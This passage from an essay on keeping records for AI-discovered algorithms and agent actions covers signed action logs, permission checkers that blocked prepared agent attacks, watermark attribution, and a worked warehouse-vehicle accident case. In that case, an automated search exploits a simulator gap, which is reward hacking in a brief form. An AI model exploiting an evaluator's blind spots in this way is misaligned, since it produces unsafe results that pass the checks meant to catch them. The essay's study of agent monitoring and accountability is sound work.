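Protecting secrets can also remove useful copies. One interface on Google's AI platform stores prompts and replies unless the customer turns storage off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. A customer that turns it off should keep its own copy of the prompts if it may need them later.

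Warehouse records also raise a privacy problem, because a vehicle that logs its distance from people also logs where they walk and how long they rest. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become an excuse to monitor workers. Collision investigators normally need to know only that a person was 1.0 m away, so the log does not have to store who it was.

### What researchers have tested

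Most tests so far have been on AI agents, not discovery runs. They suggest that good logging adds little delay. Rhodes and Kang built a prototype in which every action needs a recorded permission, and found that this added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. They then skipped the permission step or altered the logs in thousands of trials. Their checker rejected every faulty record and accepted every untouched one. As they point out, software that works as designed must produce this result, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show what would happen if an attacker stole a signing key.

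Nian and colleagues report similar results for a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, and took a median of 8.3 milliseconds while writing a signed log. Delays this short make no practical difference to a search that runs for days.

They also tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words, and someone with the key can use it to tell which of several agents wrote each passage. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, accuracy fell to 22–24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The approach could help establish which of two models wrote a line of discovered code if the provider had added the signal in advance,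 but it cannot show who approved the release.

Ojewale and colleagues published working software and described how it could help with two imagined incidents, one involving a bank's chatbot and one involving a hospital's note-taking assistant. They did not test it in a real investigation, and they say researchers still need to find out whether audit logs change how people behave. They also note that a log shows the order of events but does not prove that one caused another.

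Nobody seems to have tested whether such records help people assign responsibility correctly, which is what matters most here. A simple experiment would be to give two groups of investigators the same failed algorithm, give only one group the records, and compare both groups' conclusions with what the experimenters know to be true.

### The objection that records invite lawsuits

A company lawyer might object that any record could become evidence for the other side, and that the list of known exclusions is particularly risky because it can prove the company knew about the gap that later hurt someone. The objection is partly right, since a list of untested conditions that nobody acted on would be damaging in a negligence case.

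But a company that avoids formal records still leaves evidence that can be used against it. Ojewale and colleagues note that facts about AI systems are often scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. A court can order a company to hand those over too, and an engineer's hasty email about wet floors may look worse than a careful entry explaining why the team postponed the test. Searching thousands of messages also costs more than producing ten known files.

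The list can also protect the software firm that wrote it. If the firm told its customer in writing not to rely on the rule when floors are wet, it has a much better argument when the two companies divide the cost of an accident. A firm that writes the list but never shares it loses that argument and leaves evidence that it knew about the problem.

Any advantage a company gets from keeping no records may also shrink. If careful companies keep records because the records help them, buyers and insurers can begin to treat missing records as a sign of carelessness, though few buyers seem to ask for records yet.

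### The objection that nobody reads them

Engineers often suspect that no one reads their paperwork, and some evidence supports them. Knight Capital's staff did not act on 97 automatic emails about the code that nearly bankrupted the firm. Ordinary review comments also rarely contain what an investigator needs. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Czerwonka and colleagues in which about 15% of reviewers' comments concerned possible defects, while at least half were about keeping the code easy to maintain.

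Records for investigators can be useful even if people seldom read them. Airlines fit flight recorders to every aircraft, although investigators examine very few of the recorders. Other records should influence a decision before release, and a company can keep these short and make the next step depend on them. For example, its release software could block any discovered algorithm that has no result on held-out data.

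It is better to ask reviewers for a statement that could turn out to be wrong, such as the conditions under which the code would stop working, than to require a general explanation. Reviewers would soon fill a compulsory box for their reasons with "looks good". A colleague can check a specific statement, and an engineer can sometimes turn it into an automatic test that works even if nobody opens the file.

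### A vehicle on a wet floor

Suppose a software firm uses a hosted search service to improve the rule that controls a driverless warehouse vehicle's speed near people. The seed program allowed 2 m/s. The winning rule allows 3 m/s and brakes when a person is 1.0 m ahead. A vehicle maker builds this rule into its vehicles, and a warehouse operator buys fifty of them. A cleaning machine later leaves the warehouse floor wet. A vehicle brakes for a worker, slides into her and breaks her leg.

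The stopping distance of a vehicle is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyres and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².

| Floor | Friction μ | Old rule, 2 m/s | New rule, 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.34 m | 0.76 m |
| Wet | 0.3 | 0.68 m | 1.53 m |

With 1.0 m of clearance, the new rule is safe only on the dry floor. On the wet one, the vehicle is still moving at about 1.8 m/s when it reaches the worker. (The formula ignores the delay before the brakes act. At 3 m/s, a delay of 0.08 seconds would use up the margin even on a dry floor, so a real rule would need more room.)

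The firm's simulator had no wet floors. Every candidate that drove at 3 m/s stopped in time and delivered more goods, so the search favored the higher speed. We first assume that all four companies kept the full set of records.

The investigator starts with the vehicle. Its log records the version of the rule, a speed of 3 m/s and a deceleration of 2.9 m/s², the deceleration the formula predicts for a friction coefficient of 0.3. Weak brakes could produce the same figure, so the investigator tests the vehicle on a dry floor, where it slows at 5.9 m/s², showing that the brakes were fine. The hash of the installed program matches that of the released version, so the rule worked as its makers had built it.

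The archive shows that the third of five edits in the lineage raised the speed limit from 2 to 3 m/s. The tool provider's model wrote that edit, but the firm's evaluator rewarded it. The firm might still blame the provider's advice. If the service was AlphaEvolve, the firm could point out that Google Cloud recommends treating even hard constraints as penalties that lower the score, so an unsafe rule could win if it was fast enough. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns of this risk and advises customers to increase the penalty. The scores refute the firm's argument, because the winner never received a penalty for stopping too late, and a strict pass-or-fail test on dry floors would also have accepted it. The provider never saw the simulator and bears little responsibility.

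The evaluator's data contains 400 simulated shifts, all with a friction of 0.6. The investigator changes this to 0.3 and runs the saved programs again. The new rule fails and the old one passes, so the search made a safe product dangerous. The software firm's problem statement lists "wet floors not simulated" as a known exclusion, and a signed delivery note shows that the vehicle maker received this list, so the firm did not hide the gap. However, it could have added wet floors in an afternoon and should explain why it didn't.

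The vehicle maker's reviewer wrote that the vehicle "stops within 1.0 m in all test cases", which was true. Solving the formula for friction would have shown that the rule needs a value of at least 0.46, but the reviewer didn't record that condition. The approver released the rule the next day, with the exclusion list attached. The maker's manual allows the vehicles on damp floors. The company therefore knew that nobody had tested the rule on wet floors and sold it for use on them. This seems the most serious mistake, and the rule's named owner has to explain it.

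The warehouse operator's incident log contains two near misses on wet floors in the previous month. A shift supervisor reported both and asked for the vehicles to stop during cleaning. Her manager refused because of a backlog of orders. The operator therefore shares responsibility, and the log protects the supervisor, who was nearest to the accident and might otherwise have taken the blame.

Under the EU's rules, the worker can claim the full amount from the vehicle maker, and probably from the software firm as the maker of a defective component. The records therefore mostly affect how the companies divide the bill afterwards. If the software firm had never sent its list, most of the blame would shift to that firm, and if the manual had banned wet floors, the operator would bear more of it.

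The records also help prevent the next accident. The vehicle maker's log lists every warehouse that runs the rule, so the maker can restore the 2 m/s limit at all of them on the same day.

Now suppose that the companies kept only the released program. The worker can still do fairly well, because an expert can drive an identical vehicle on a wet floor and measure that it needs 1.53 m to stop. It is much harder to establish why the vehicle was dangerous and who knew. Each company can tell a plausible story:

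| Company | What it can now claim | What would have settled the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | The customer's tests selected the rule | The evaluator and the scores |
| Software firm | The vehicle maker knew the rule was only for dry floors | The exclusion list and the delivery note |
| Vehicle maker | The supplier said the rule was fully tested | The same list, and the reviewer's reasons |
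| Warehouse operator | The vehicles had never slid before | The supervisor's reports |

Repeating the search would not help much, because without the simulator nobody knows what the original search rewarded. The only evidence that the supervisor raised the alarm is her own account.

The worker's case is much weaker if the vehicle maker has since updated all its vehicles and kept no copy of the old rule. Her expert can then test only the new version, which may work properly. With no log of speed or friction, the operator could argue that she stepped out too late for any vehicle to stop, and she might have too little evidence for a court to presume a defect.

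Even if she wins, the companies may pay her without learning that the simulator had no wet floors. The software firm could then reuse the simulator for its next search.
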